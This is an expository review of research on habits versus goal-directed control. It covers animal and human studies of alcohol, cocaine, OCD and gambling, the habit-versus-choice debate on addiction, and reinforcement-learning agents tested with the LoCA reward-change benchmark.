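Not every alcohol experiment has found a habit. In one that Giannone and colleagues describe, rats pressing for alcohol or for a 10% sucrose solution stayed goal-directed after long training. Rats working for a very weak sucrose solution gave conflicting results on the two standard tests for a habit. Drinking their fill beforehand did not reduce their pressing, but they pressed less when the solution began to arrive without pressing.

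### The 2024 meta-analysis

Giannone and colleagues found ten animal studies that compared alcohol exposure with no exposure, and combined their 17 comparisons, which covered 203 exposed animals and 201 unexposed ones. For each group, they measured in standard deviations how much pressing fell after devaluation or contingency degradation.

The fall in pressing after devaluation was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller in the alcohol groups (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.90), but these animals still reduced their pressing significantly. Alcohol seems to weaken goal-directed control without replacing it.

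Neither the type of reward nor the way the animals received alcohol made a significant difference, though 17 comparisons are too few to rule one out. Giannone and colleagues see no clear sign of publication bias. Their test for it was not significant for the exposed and unexposed groups separately, but it was when they combined all the results (p = 0.012), so missing negative studies may have inflated the estimate somewhat.

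Two of the studies gave rats a choice between a devalued food and one that had kept its value. After six or eight weeks of access to alcohol, these rats avoided the devalued food just as well as rats given no alcohol. They had drunk the alcohol voluntarily, so their doses were probably lower than those from vapour, which could also explain the result. In one of the studies, the experimenters then switched which lever gave which food. After the switch, the alcohol-exposed rats failed to adjust to devaluation, while the others still could. This looks more like trouble updating knowledge of what each lever does than like an old habit, because the pairings were new.

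Rats can press a lever for alcohol out of habit even when they have a choice of rewards. In a 2002 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, rats pressed one lever for alcohol and another for food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing for food, but devaluing the alcohol did not reduce pressing for alcohol.

Animal studies also give little support to the idea that habits lead to compulsive drinking. In one study of 47 rats, the five with the most addiction-like drinking were no less sensitive to devaluation than the rest. In another, 17 of 26 rats became insensitive to devaluation. Six of the seven rats that later kept seeking or drinking alcohol despite shocks or a bitter taste came from this group, but most of the group never became compulsive.

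### People with OCD

The fruit game described at the start left it unclear whether the patients had strong habits or just knew too little about the outcomes. Foerde (2025), in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*, describes this kind of test as a competition between learning that links the cue directly to the response and learning that links the response to its outcome. A patient who has learned the link between response and outcome poorly will respond out of habit, even if the habit is no stronger than normal.

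Claire Gillan and colleagues designed the shock-avoidance experiment described earlier to create a habit through long training. They tested 25 patients with OCD and 25 people without it, once after brief training and again after much more. After brief training, the two groups adjusted equally well when one wrist could no longer be shocked. After long training, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the other group.

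This is better evidence for an excess of habit, because a general weakness in using outcomes should have affected the patients after brief training too. But the experiment was small, and lingering doubt about the wires might also explain the result.

Similar tests in anorexia nervosa, another disorder with rigid and harmful routines, have mostly found no shift towards habit. Foerde describes two experiments in which patients did as well as controls on a game like the one with the fruits, and also when the task was to avoid an unpleasant noise and the experimenters disconnected one side of the headphones. One later study found a shift towards habit in patients who mainly restrict their food, while another found none in patients who binge and purge. Yet people with anorexia consistently report strong habits in questionnaires. Either they are describing something that these tasks don't measure,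 or they mean something different by "habit".

### People dependent on alcohol or cocaine

Giannone and colleagues found only two devaluation studies of people with alcohol use disorder. In one, from 2013, 31 patients and 19 controls learned responses that earned different pictures. The groups learned the responses equally well, but the patients knew less about which response led to which outcome. Using pictures of alcohol instead of fruit made no difference. The study doesn't directly show a habit, because it left out the usual final test, in which people have to hold back from responding for devalued outcomes.

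The more recent study came closer to the animal procedure. Thirty-eight patients and 22 controls pressed buttons for two snacks. The experimenters then made one snack taste bitter and showed a video of it infested with worms. Patients and controls turned away from that snack to the same extent. The rodent results therefore haven't clearly carried over to people, at least when the reward is a snack.

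In 2016, Karen Ersche and colleagues reported stronger evidence of habit in cocaine addiction. Seventy-two people with cocaine addiction and 53 without it learned to respond for rewards, some of which then lost their value. With longer training, the cocaine users responded more accurately but became less sensitive to whether the reward was still worth having. They showed no such effect when the task was to avoid shocks, although the patients with OCD had. If both results hold, neither group forms stronger habits in general, and the effect depends on whether the person is seeking a reward or avoiding harm.

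Giannone and colleagues also describe a contingency degradation test in people with cocaine use disorder. Participants with lower glutamate turnover in the putamen, a part of the striatum, behaved more habitually in the test.

Laboratory tasks like these use new responses that people learn within hours or days, and drinking or drug use may involve a different kind of habit. Sjoerds, Luigjes and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Habits and Motivation in Human Drug Addiction*, imagine a man who has been abstinent for months, visits an old drinking companion and finds himself walking to the fridge for a beer. He might do this without any urge, as people wash their hands after using the toilet. Or the house might make him crave a drink, and he might want the beer to relieve the craving. Both responses can look automatic, but only the second should weaken if a beer would no longer relieve the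 craving.

### Trying to create habits through practice

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty appeared to produce habits in healthy people through practice. People pressed buttons for two snacks on an interval schedule, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it about as much as before. Activity in the back of the putamen, which corresponds roughly to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, had increased with training.

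In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining. They used several devaluation procedures, and longer training did not make people less sensitive to the loss of an outcome's value in any of the experiments. They also couldn't reproduce the earlier result with snacks. Gillan and Trevor Robbins were on the team, and a success would have supported their theory of OCD.

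Eva Pool and colleagues then ran a preregistered study across four laboratories, again varying how long people trained. In 2022 they reported that the amount of training had no overall effect on how habitual people's behavior was. An exploratory analysis suggested that less stressed people became more habitual with practice, while more stressed people were already habitual after moderate training. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, but it needs a separate test because the researchers found the pattern only after looking at the data.

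These failures also make the clinical results harder to interpret. If pressing for a crossed-out fruit measures the strength of a habit, more practice should produce more of these errors, but in healthy people it generally doesn't. The errors may therefore depend more on how well someone remembers and uses the outcomes than on how strongly the cue triggers the response. In the shock and cocaine experiments, however, longer training did make patients less sensitive to devaluation. This effect may be easier to produce in patients, or these may be chance findings from single studies.

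There are several possible reasons why overtraining works better in rats. A few days of practice is short compared with the years behind a real habit. Giannone and colleagues point out that human experiments often use points or money, while rats work for food or drink. Many human tasks also teach several responses and outcomes at once, and rats given similar training stay goal-directed. Telling people that an outcome is now worthless also gives them an obvious reason to stop and think.

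Later experiments limited the time people had to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each of four symbols, then swapped the correct keys for two of them. Once people had learned the new keys, they had to respond at a set moment, sometimes very soon after the symbol appeared. People who had practised the original keys for four days often pressed the old key when they had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the new one when they had more time. People with little practice on the original keys did not show this tendency.

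This suggests that practice had created a habit that people could override if they had a few hundred milliseconds more. An ordinary devaluation test would miss such a habit because it gives people enough time to correct themselves. But Hardwick and colleagues changed which key was correct without changing the outcome's value, so they didn't show that people would pursue something they no longer wanted.

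In 2020, David Luque and colleagues trained people for up to three days, devalued some outcomes and measured how quickly the participants switched to another response. They could switch, but they were slower to abandon responses they had practised for longer.

Overtraining therefore does seem to produce habits in healthy people, but mostly weak ones that show up as slow responses or as errors made in a hurry. These habits are much milder than compulsions such as washing for hours.

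### A strong habit or weak goal-directed control

An animal that ignores devaluation may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak goal-directed control. The table uses invented numbers to show how an animal of each kind would behave if habit and goal-directed control add together, as Perez and Dickinson propose.

| Imaginary rat | Presses a minute from habit | Presses a minute from goal-directed control | Total when it wants the food | Total after devaluation |
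|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Strong habit | 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Weak goal-directed control | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The rat with a strong habit presses a lot for food it no longer wants, but six fewer times a minute than it did before devaluation. Only the rat with weak goal-directed control keeps pressing at nearly the same rate. If the two kinds of control add together, insensitivity to devaluation is a sign of weak goal-directed control, however strong the habit.

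The matched rats from 1983 fit this pattern. After devaluation, the rats trained on the ratio schedule pressed about as much as those trained on the interval schedule. Both groups seem to have had similar habits, but the interval rats ignored the food's value because they lacked the goal-directed control that the ratio rats also had.

The alcohol experiments fit simple addition less well. Low doses of a drug that blocks receptors in the dorsolateral striatum made rats press less when they had just drunk alcohol than when they had not. If the drug had only removed some habitual pressing, it should have lowered pressing by the same amount in both conditions. The habit seems to have been stopping the rats from using what they knew. If habits compete with goal-directed control in this way, a strong habit can make an animal insensitive to devaluation even though its knowledge is intact.

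Bouton's experiments also suggest that goal-directed control survives the formation of a habit. Rats that had become insensitive to devaluation could become sensitive again after receiving unexpected food or moving to a different place, even though they had learned nothing new about what the lever produced.

Because the two systems compete, either weakening habit or strengthening goal-directed control can restore sensitivity to devaluation. Corbit and colleagues restored it by suppressing the region that supports habits, and in the vapour experiment, boosting a pathway that supports goal-directed control had the same effect. Recovery shows that the animal still knows what its action leads to, but it doesn't show whether the original problem was too much habit or too little goal-directed control.

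When a game asks people to withhold responses for devalued outcomes, they need goal-directed control to stop a response that the cue has already prompted. Weak control therefore leads to more of these responses, just as a strong habit does. Counting the responses can't distinguish between these causes, so it matters more what the person knows about the outcomes and whether the extra responses appear only after long training.

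The fruit game and the 2013 alcohol study point mainly to weak goal-directed control, because the patients in both knew less about the outcomes. The shock experiment in OCD and the reward task in cocaine addiction point more towards habit, because long training made the patients less sensitive. Giving patients more time to respond would be a useful further check, because it should help someone who knows that the outcome is worthless but responds too quickly, and do little for someone who never learned which response led to it.

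## Compulsion in daily life, and whether addiction is habit or choice

Real compulsions are hard to test by devaluation because experimenters can't make cleanliness worthless to someone who fears contamination. Some researchers therefore ask people about their compulsions several times a day and look for what comes before each one.

Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*, followed 179 people for six weeks. Each person chose one behaviour to track. Sixty-three chose a typical OCD behaviour such as checking or cleaning, 52 chose binge eating, and 64 chose checking their phone. Only 56 had a diagnosis. Three times a day, five hours apart, participants reported in an app how much time they had spent on the behaviour in the past two hours. They also reported urges to start it, attempts to resist it, repetitive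 distressing thoughts, anxiety and several other feelings.

In the same report, compulsions were much more closely linked to urges (β = 0.61, so a one-unit rise in one rating went with a rise of about 0.61 in the other) than to obsessive thoughts (β = 0.21) or anxiety (β = 0.15). Urges were the most closely linked to compulsions in all three groups.

Urges also predicted how much time people would spend on the behaviour five hours later, even after allowing for how much they were already doing it. This effect was small (β = 0.09), as was the effect of trying to resist (β = 0.05). Obsessive thoughts and anxiety did not predict later compulsions.

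### Why urges might point to habit

Teckentrup and colleagues think their results fit a habit, in which a cue sets off the urge to act, better than clinicians' traditional view that compulsions are mainly a response to frightening thoughts. If the traditional view were right, thoughts and anxiety should predict compulsions well. The researchers cite laboratory studies in which healthy people began to feel urges to perform a meaningless action after repeating it.

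They also measured mental speed by how long people took to answer each question. People had stronger urges and spent more time on their compulsions when they were slower than usual. This resembles laboratory findings that people act more habitually when they are distracted or stressed. But slow answers were associated with almost every unpleasant feeling in the study, so they are weak evidence about compulsions in particular.

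The five-hour gap is a more serious problem. In an earlier study that Teckentrup and colleagues describe, patients' urges rose before a mental compulsion and fell within about a minute of performing it. If someone washes their hands thirty seconds after a thought about germs, reports five hours apart will miss the connection. Compulsions did not predict later obsessive thoughts either, but the gap also makes it hard to test the idea that compulsions come first and produce the obsessions.

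The wording of the questions may have favoured urges too. The question about urges named the behaviour the person was tracking, while the one about thoughts covered distressing thoughts of any kind. Many people who binge or check their phones may have no obsession to report. Compulsions were more closely tied to obsessive thoughts in the OCD group than in the binge-eating group.

A two-step game gave no further support for the habit view. Among the 143 people with usable scores, those who planned less did not report more compulsive behaviour. Teckentrup and colleagues point out that the link in earlier studies was so weak that detecting it would take hundreds of people.

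### What an urge could be for

Even if urges do cause compulsions, the compulsions may not be habits. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* discusses Trevor Robbins's suggestion that the feeling that one must take a drug may be a rationalisation. He has compared this feeling to the urges in Tourette's syndrome, which he thinks are probably not motivated. According to the review, it is doubtful that anyone experiences drug seeking as an involuntary tic. The review also discusses a third possibility, that the urge itself is distressing and people act to make it stop.

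In that case the behaviour has a goal. Someone may know that their hands are clean and wash them anyway, because washing ends the urge. An experimenter who convinced this person that there were no germs would be devaluing the wrong outcome, so the person would keep washing and appear to have a habit. A better test would be whether the person still washes once washing no longer brings relief. The reports in the 2026 study were too far apart to show whether the behaviour brought relief.

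### Planning and self-control outside the laboratory

Two other studies compared people's planning in a two-step game with what they did in daily life. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* followed 67 people with alcohol use disorder for up to a year. Every eight days, they reported on their phones whether they planned to drink less than usual, and every second day they reported how much they had drunk.

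People with a higher w drank less in weeks when they planned to cut down than in weeks when they had no particular plan. For people with a lower w, such a plan made less difference. In the fitted model, estimated drinking on days covered by such a plan was about 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest w and about 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. Both figures are far below the group's average of 32 grams a day, partly because the model uses a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of heavy drinking days. The difference seemed to come from days without any alcohol rather than from smaller amounts on drinking days, and it remained after adjustment for working memory, reasoning and mental speed.

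People with a higher w were no more likely to plan to cut down, and they drank no less than others when they had no such plan. So planning ability seems to help people carry out a goal without making them more likely to adopt it. This doesn't show that people with a low w drank out of habit, since they may have meant to cut down on Monday but preferred to drink by Friday.

Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, studied desires of all kinds in 236 adults from the general population. Eight times a day for a week, participants reported whether they had felt a desire, whether it conflicted with another goal and whether they had acted on it. They acted on 56% of the desires that conflicted with another goal.

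Neither w nor two EEG markers of planning predicted how often people acted on their desires. People were more likely to act when the desire was strong and less likely when it clashed badly with a goal. The effect of strength is partly built into the analysis, which counted every report without a desire as a zero-strength desire that the person had not acted on.

Among people who were highly compulsive but not impulsive, those with stronger signs of planning on one of the EEG markers acted on more desires. Dück and colleagues suggest that such people are very aware of their conflicting goals but can't use that awareness to stop themselves. The evidence for this is weak. The two key effects only just reached significance (p = 0.033 and 0.037), and adding them to the model did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity. The markers also predicted nothing when Dück and colleagues looked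 only at desires that conflicted with a goal, which is where self-control should matter most.

The two studies don't necessarily disagree. The first found that planning helped only when people had a plan to drink less, while the second looked at whether people gave in to desires in general. Being good at planning doesn't give someone who wants a slice of cake a reason to eat less of it.

### From choice to habit to compulsion

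The best-known habit theory of addiction comes from Everitt and Robbins. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* (Everitt, 2014), people first seek a drug because of what they expect from it. After enough repetition, cues they associate with the drug trigger the seeking directly. Drug use becomes compulsive when the prefrontal cortex can no longer restrain the habit. During this progression, control over the behaviour moves from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Only some users become compulsive, and impulsive people are at greater risk.

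Everitt and Robbins need this last stage because drug users, unlike animals in a devaluation test, usually get the drug. If the drug stopped being worth taking, experiencing this should gradually weaken a habit that depends on reward. They propose that a loss of inhibition prevents this correction.

### Choosing an overvalued drug

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that most addicted people take drugs because they expect large benefits from them, especially when distressed. To use invented numbers, suppose someone values drinking at 5 and staying sober at 6 on an ordinary evening, so they stay sober. After a terrible day, they also expect alcohol to bring relief worth 3, which raises the value of drinking to 8, so they drink. By the next morning the distress has passed, the values have returned to 5 and 6, and they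 sincerely regret drinking. They chose what they valued most on both evenings, so habit isn't needed to explain the relapse.

An experiment with smokers shows how distress might have this effect. The smokers learned to make one choice for tobacco points and another for food points, then smoked until they wanted no more. The experimenters put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one, and tested their choices without showing what they had earned. Smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as people should if they are acting on its current value. Those whose mood had worsened chose it more, even though they had just smoked. Hogarth concludes that low mood raised the value they expected from tobacco. Low mood could instead be a cue that triggers smoking directly, as Hogarth acknowledges other researchers often assume.

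*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) provides the main evidence about severity. It reviews 27 studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward, and in every one, more dependent people chose the drug more often. Four studies also tested whether more dependent people were less sensitive to a change in the drug's value, and none found that they were. In one of these, a dose of nicotine made less dependent smokers choose tobacco less and more dependent smokers choose it more, so the more dependent smokers were still responding to the nicotine.

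The result is consistent across the 27 studies, but it doesn't rule out habit. Most of them measured dependence by how often people used the drug, and frequent users would probably choose it more often on either theory. The four devaluation studies are more relevant, but they tested student smokers and drinkers, few of whom are likely to have reached the late stage that Everitt and Robbins describe.

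Dependence also did not consistently predict who would respond to distress. More dependent people reacted more strongly to a bad mood in four of seven tests, while people who said they used the drug to cope did so in eight of ten. Distress may therefore matter much more for some users than for others.

Hogarth's 2020 review also covers people in treatment and heavy users. Of 11 devaluation tests in drug users, eight did not support habit theory. In the other three, which included the study of cocaine addiction described earlier, the people who seemed more habitual also knew less about the task. The cocaine users were worse at reporting which picture went with which reward and which response went with which picture. The second weakness is hard for habit theory to explain, because a strong habit should be a strong link between a picture and a response. Hogarth thinks the cocaine users were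 simply less engaged in the task.

Animals that keep seeking a drug despite electric shocks may also be pursuing a valued goal. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both this persistence and how much the animals valued the drug, for example by how hard they would work for it. In 11 of those studies, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more. These animals may have felt the shocks as much as the others did and found the drug worth the pain.

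### The replies

Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, take a position between the two sides. They accept that drug use can become a habit, but doubt that shocking animals tells us much about compulsion in people. The shock comes immediately after the animal's response, whereas liver disease may take years of drinking to develop. A person who drinks despite that risk may be giving too little weight to a distant harm rather than being unable to respond to punishment.

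They also doubt that addiction feels like OCD. One of their examples is a patient who had OCD, alcohol dependence and a gambling problem. He could put off his rituals only for very short periods, because stopping was so unpleasant. His craving for alcohol came unexpectedly when something reminded him of drinking, and his craving to gamble usually came at six in the evening, when he used to gamble online. This is only one patient, but his account suggests researchers should be careful about explaining all three problems the same way.

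In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) replied that habit theory does not imply that drug users are "autonomous robots". They can know about the harm and want to stop, yet still respond to a cue because their inhibition is weak. Most habits never become compulsions, and only an estimated 15% to 20% of drug users develop an addiction. Ersche also objected that critics had counted studies for and against the theory without combining their results statistically. This objection is fair, because a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

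But Ersche, who led the cocaine study, conceded that habit may not be the only route to compulsion, because a person's goals can narrow until drugs are worth more to them than anything else. Someone might drink out of habit in a familiar place and make a goal-directed choice to drink when an unexpected opportunity comes up. Either kind of drinking could get out of control.

In *Motivated reasoning and scientific racism in compulsion theory of human addiction* (2024), Hogarth updated the count and found that 12 of 15 tests contradicted habit theory. He argued that a participant who is bored or has misunderstood the instructions gets the same score as one with a strong habit. He also compared the field to racist research on intelligence, because it attributes drug users' low scores to addiction without first ruling out poverty, stress and other disadvantages. The comparison is provocative,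 but the methodological point is sound. If hardship makes people both less engaged in a task and more likely to use drugs, drug use will be correlated with low scores even if habit plays no part.

Hogarth added that no longitudinal studies show poor task performance coming before addiction. There is at least some evidence of this kind for binge drinking, though that is not the same as addiction. The study of drinking intentions cites earlier research in which young men who planned less later had a steeper rise in binge drinking over three years.

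Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, rejected the comparison with racism. They wrote that saying someone has a drug habit does not imply that the person is impaired, because habits are useful. Without them, nobody could drive and hold a complicated conversation at the same time. They think a person's drug use can become habitual while the rest of their behaviour stays goal-directed. On this view, it isn't surprising that drug users often do well in a devaluation test with snacks, since such a test could miss a habit limited to drugs.

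That makes the theory harder to disprove with the usual laboratory tasks, so its supporters need to test drug use itself. The four studies in Hogarth and Field's review devalued drugs and found no sign that dependence made people insensitive to the devaluation. But they used choices that people had only just learned in the laboratory, so they did not test a routine such as pouring a drink after work.

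Goals and habits may also work together. The 2024 article by Heinz and colleagues describes a study of patients who had been through detoxification. More habitual decision-making was linked to relapse, but only in those who also expected a lot from alcohol. If this is right, neither side's explanation is enough on its own for these patients.

### Gambling

Gambling is a useful test of the habit theory of addiction because it involves no drug. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026), in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, found limited evidence that people with gambling problems rely more on habit. They found no studies that used outcome devaluation, so most of the direct evidence comes from six studies with the two-step task. Three of these found less planning in people with gambling problems, but there was little sign of more model-free learning.

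In one of the six, 30 regular slot-machine players did the task in both a café and a casino. They planned more in the casino, although the researchers had expected them to be more habitual there. A later experiment with virtual versions of the two places found the same effect in people with and without gambling problems. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gambling surroundings stop people from planning, though the players were planning how to win points in a laboratory game, not deciding whether to gamble.

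There are better signs of habit in how people use slot machines. In another study, 60 students who had never played one completed three sessions of 200 spins on a realistic simulator. With practice, they bet faster and changed the size of their bets less often. But their pauses after big wins grew longer, so they were still responding to outcomes. Van Timmeren and Clark suggest that a win's sounds and lights may trigger the pause, which would make it part of the habit. Without a devaluation test, it is hard to tell.

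Their review also suggests how gambling could become habitual, even though uncertain rewards seemed to protect against habit in animal experiments. Wins are unpredictable, but excitement and escape from distress may come with every bet. If those are the real rewards, gambling is much more predictable than it looks. However, the same rewards could equally be goals. A gambler who plays to forget their worries gets what they want even when they lose, and an observer who counts only the money would wrongly conclude that they don't care about outcomes.

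Van Timmeren and Clark point out that going to a casino or finding more money to bet also takes planning. A person could carefully plan the trip and then press the button out of habit once they sit down.

### Choosing the right correction

A person who keeps drinking despite the harm may be repeating an old routine, or may be competently pursuing something they value too highly, so persistence and harm are not enough to diagnose a habit. Habitual drinking should depend heavily on familiar cues, whereas someone who overvalues alcohol should drink less when something else meets the same need.

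The two problems call for different treatment. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a 2026 review of addiction treatment, argues that information and motivation are often not enough once drug seeking has become automatic. It recommends rehearsing new behaviour and exposing people to drug cues while they practise not responding. In an example from the 2025 reply by Heinz and colleagues, people with alcohol use disorder changed an automatic tendency to approach alcohol, but only with intensive training.

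This kind of practice may do little for someone who drinks because it is the best relief they know. Hogarth and Field suggest that recovery depends on changing how much the drug is worth compared with other rewards. That could mean treating the person's depression or helping them find work and company they would lose by drinking. Health warnings can help too, since they made smokers in some of the devaluation studies choose tobacco less.

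Many people may need both kinds of help. Someone who drinks automatically at home every evening and deliberately seeks out alcohol after an argument could break the evening routine and still relapse after the next argument.

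## Reinforcement learning agents whose reward is changed

Researchers can change an artificial agent's reward by editing a number, which is easier than making alcohol worthless to someone who drinks. They can also switch off the agent's learning during a test and look at the rewards it predicts. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this kind, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), modelled on tests of planning in people and animals.

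### The LoCA test, phase by phase

The agent moves around a space with two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching T1 earns 4 points, reaching T2 earns 2, and reaching either ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. T1 lies inside a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

In the first phase, the agent starts anywhere in the space and trains until its behaviour settles. If it is 12 steps from each goal and has a discount factor of 0.97, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97^12, or about 2.8, and T2 is worth about 1.4, so the agent should head for T1.

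In the second phase, the researchers lower the reward at T1 to 1 point without giving the agent any signal. They also start every episode inside the T1 zone, so the agent learns T1's new reward but doesn't see the rest of the space. From 12 steps away, T1 is now worth about 0.7 and T2 still about 1.4.

The researchers then put the agent back in the middle. A planner can combine the new reward with what it has already learned about the space and head for T2. A purely model-free learner has corrected only the values inside the zone, so it should still head for T1.

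In the original version, the agent keeps training in this third phase, and the researchers measure how much training it needs before it reliably reaches T2. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) move the main test into the second phase. They pause learning at intervals and start test runs from all over the space. An agent passes if it eventually scores close to the maximum. They draw no conclusion about agents that never did well in the first phase.

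### How this compares with devaluing a rat's food

The agent has to apply something it learned in one place to a choice it makes in another, much like a rat that learns to dislike its pellets while away from the lever. Pausing the agent's learning serves the same purpose as withholding food from the rat during the test.

This test differs from the rat experiments in several ways. T1 still gives some reward and the agent has a better option, whereas a rat with one lever can only press or not press. The agent learns the new reward by walking to T1, so even a model-free learner corrects the last few steps of the route. Every agent also trains until it does well, so the test can't show whether extra training makes behaviour more habitual.

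The most important difference is that the second phase can last long enough for a neural network to forget the rest of the space, as if a rat forgot the lever while it was ill. An agent that fails may therefore be using outdated stored values, as a habit-like account would predict, or planning with a bad model.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on simple agents in a small grid. They measured failure in training steps, weighting each step by the share of test runs that missed T2.

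| Agent | Training lost after the change |
|---|---|
| Learns a model and plans fully | 0 steps |
| Learns a model but updates only the value of its current position | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method | 14,920 |
| Learns a model that predicts two steps ahead | 24,870 |
| Learns a model that predicts five steps ahead | 34,770 |
| Q-learning, another standard model-free method | 39,520 |

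The full planner lost nothing even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. But having a model was not enough on its own, because the agents that predicted several steps ahead did worse than Sarsa(λ).

The main subject was MuZero, a program that had learned Go and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned itself. It had to drive an underpowered cart either to the top of a hill (T1) or to a near stop at the bottom (T2). The best version of MuZero lost 2,240 steps after the change, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). When both learned the changed task from scratch, this version of MuZero was slower, so its advantage after the change probably came from using what it already knew. Still, an ideal planner would have lost no steps, and the task was easy for such a strong program.

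PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, could not learn the cart task, so the 2020 experiment gave no result for it. Wan and colleagues later tested PlaNet on a task that suited it better. They also gave this task to DreamerV2, which trains on experience simulated by its model. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm from camera images and had to move the tip to one of two targets. Both did well in the first phase, but neither adapted when the reward changed.

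### Outdated values and outdated models

To find out why, Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners in a grid. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. It simulated moves from randomly chosen positions, so what it learned about T1 also updated its value estimates for places it had not visited recently.

One of the other agents updated only the value of the position it was in. During the second phase, it updated only positions inside the T1 zone, so all other positions kept their old values. Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly for a similar reason, because it learned values only for situations it had visited.

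This is the failure most like a habit, since an outdated stored value drives the choice. But the planner mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, rather than continuing to go to T1, probably because the values inside the zone had fallen while those just outside were still high. The agent therefore avoided entering the zone but had no reason to leave the area. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting its single point, much as a rat with a habit keeps pressing the lever.

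The third planner's model predicted two steps ahead, assuming the agent would keep behaving as it had before. By the end of the first phase, the agent was heading for T1. The model therefore had this old policy built into it, and replacing the reward at T1 could not remove it.

The successor representation has a related weakness. As Carvalho and colleagues point out, it can pass a devaluation test that changes only the reward. LoCA should be harder for it because the agent now needs a route to T2, and its stored predictions of future states mostly describe the route to T1.

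PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem. Both train on a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. If the old data stayed in the buffer after the reward changed, most of the recorded visits to T1 still showed a reward of 4, and the model overestimated the reward there. If the researchers cleared the buffer first, the model learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Changing the size of the buffer only replaces one problem with the other.

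Neither problem is much like a habit. In a later experiment, DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 points at T1, where the true reward was 1. An agent that expects 2.5 points at T1 and 2 at T2 has good reason to choose T1. It is planning towards a reward that no longer exists, so correcting the prediction should change what it does.

PlaNet provides the clearest evidence for this explanation. It plans each action from its model and has no stored value function, so an outdated value can't have caused its failure. DreamerV2 learns a policy as well as a model, so outdated behaviour could have contributed to its failure.

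### Repairing the memory

Wan and colleagues got one agent to adapt by using a simpler kind of model instead of neural networks. In this model, learning about one situation affects the predictions for only a few others. The agent also trained on simulated experience starting from situations it had recently visited. After the reward changed, it came close to the best possible score on the cart task, while a neural-network version of the same agent failed.

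The following year, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a way to keep the neural networks. An ordinary buffer, once full, discards its oldest memory, whereas theirs discards the oldest memory from the same neighbourhood as the new one. After the reward changes, new visits to T1 replace old visits to T1, and memories of the rest of the space stay in the buffer.

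The agent first has to learn which situations are neighbours, so it explores at random and trains a network to place two situations close together if one action leads from one to the other. On the cart task, the new buffer held about 30,000 memories, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and only the agent with the new buffer adapted.

The same change let both PlaNet and DreamerV2 pass the test with the robot arm. DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1, while its predictions for the rest of the space stayed accurate. PlaNet has no stored values to correct, so its recovery is strong evidence that the error had been in the model. The repair may also help correct stored values in agents that practise in imagination, because they practise from situations they remember.

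Whether an agent appears to adapt can also depend on when it is tested. In a small grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers adapted at first and then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new memories of T1 as well as old memories of everywhere else. As the old memories dropped out, the agents forgot the rest of the grid.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, in places that were easy to explore. Reaching a goal with the arm took about 25 actions, and they expect longer tasks to require better planning as well as a better memory.

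In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) split the agent's model into parts. The agent groups situations by the reward they bring, and in these tests it always found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. It keeps separate memories and a separate reward predictor for each group. When a reward looks unlike any it has seen before, the agent clears that group's memories and retrains only that group's reward predictor.

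These agents adapted faster than those with the 2023 buffer, including when the rewards were noisy and when the T1 zone became slippery in the second phase. An agent that kept three complete models needed three times as much memory and time as an ordinary agent, but a version with one shared network and separate reward predictors needed about the same amount as an ordinary one.

The method depends on the agent noticing a change. A sudden drop from 4 points to 1 is easy to notice, but a slow decline in a noisy reward might not be. Sorting situations by reward is also unusually easy with only three levels. Both repairs retrain the agent, so they can't help one that has stopped learning.

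### Tests of newer agents

DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, also had trouble when the rules changed. *Mars* (2024) describes a DreamerV3 agent that trained in the survival game Crafter and then played in worlds where some rules went against common sense. Its average reward fell from 11.5 in the original world to 6.4 in the altered world where it did best, and to 1.2 when the terrain, survival and task rules all changed. These changes are larger than the one in LoCA, and they mainly test whether the agent's knowledge of the world still applies.

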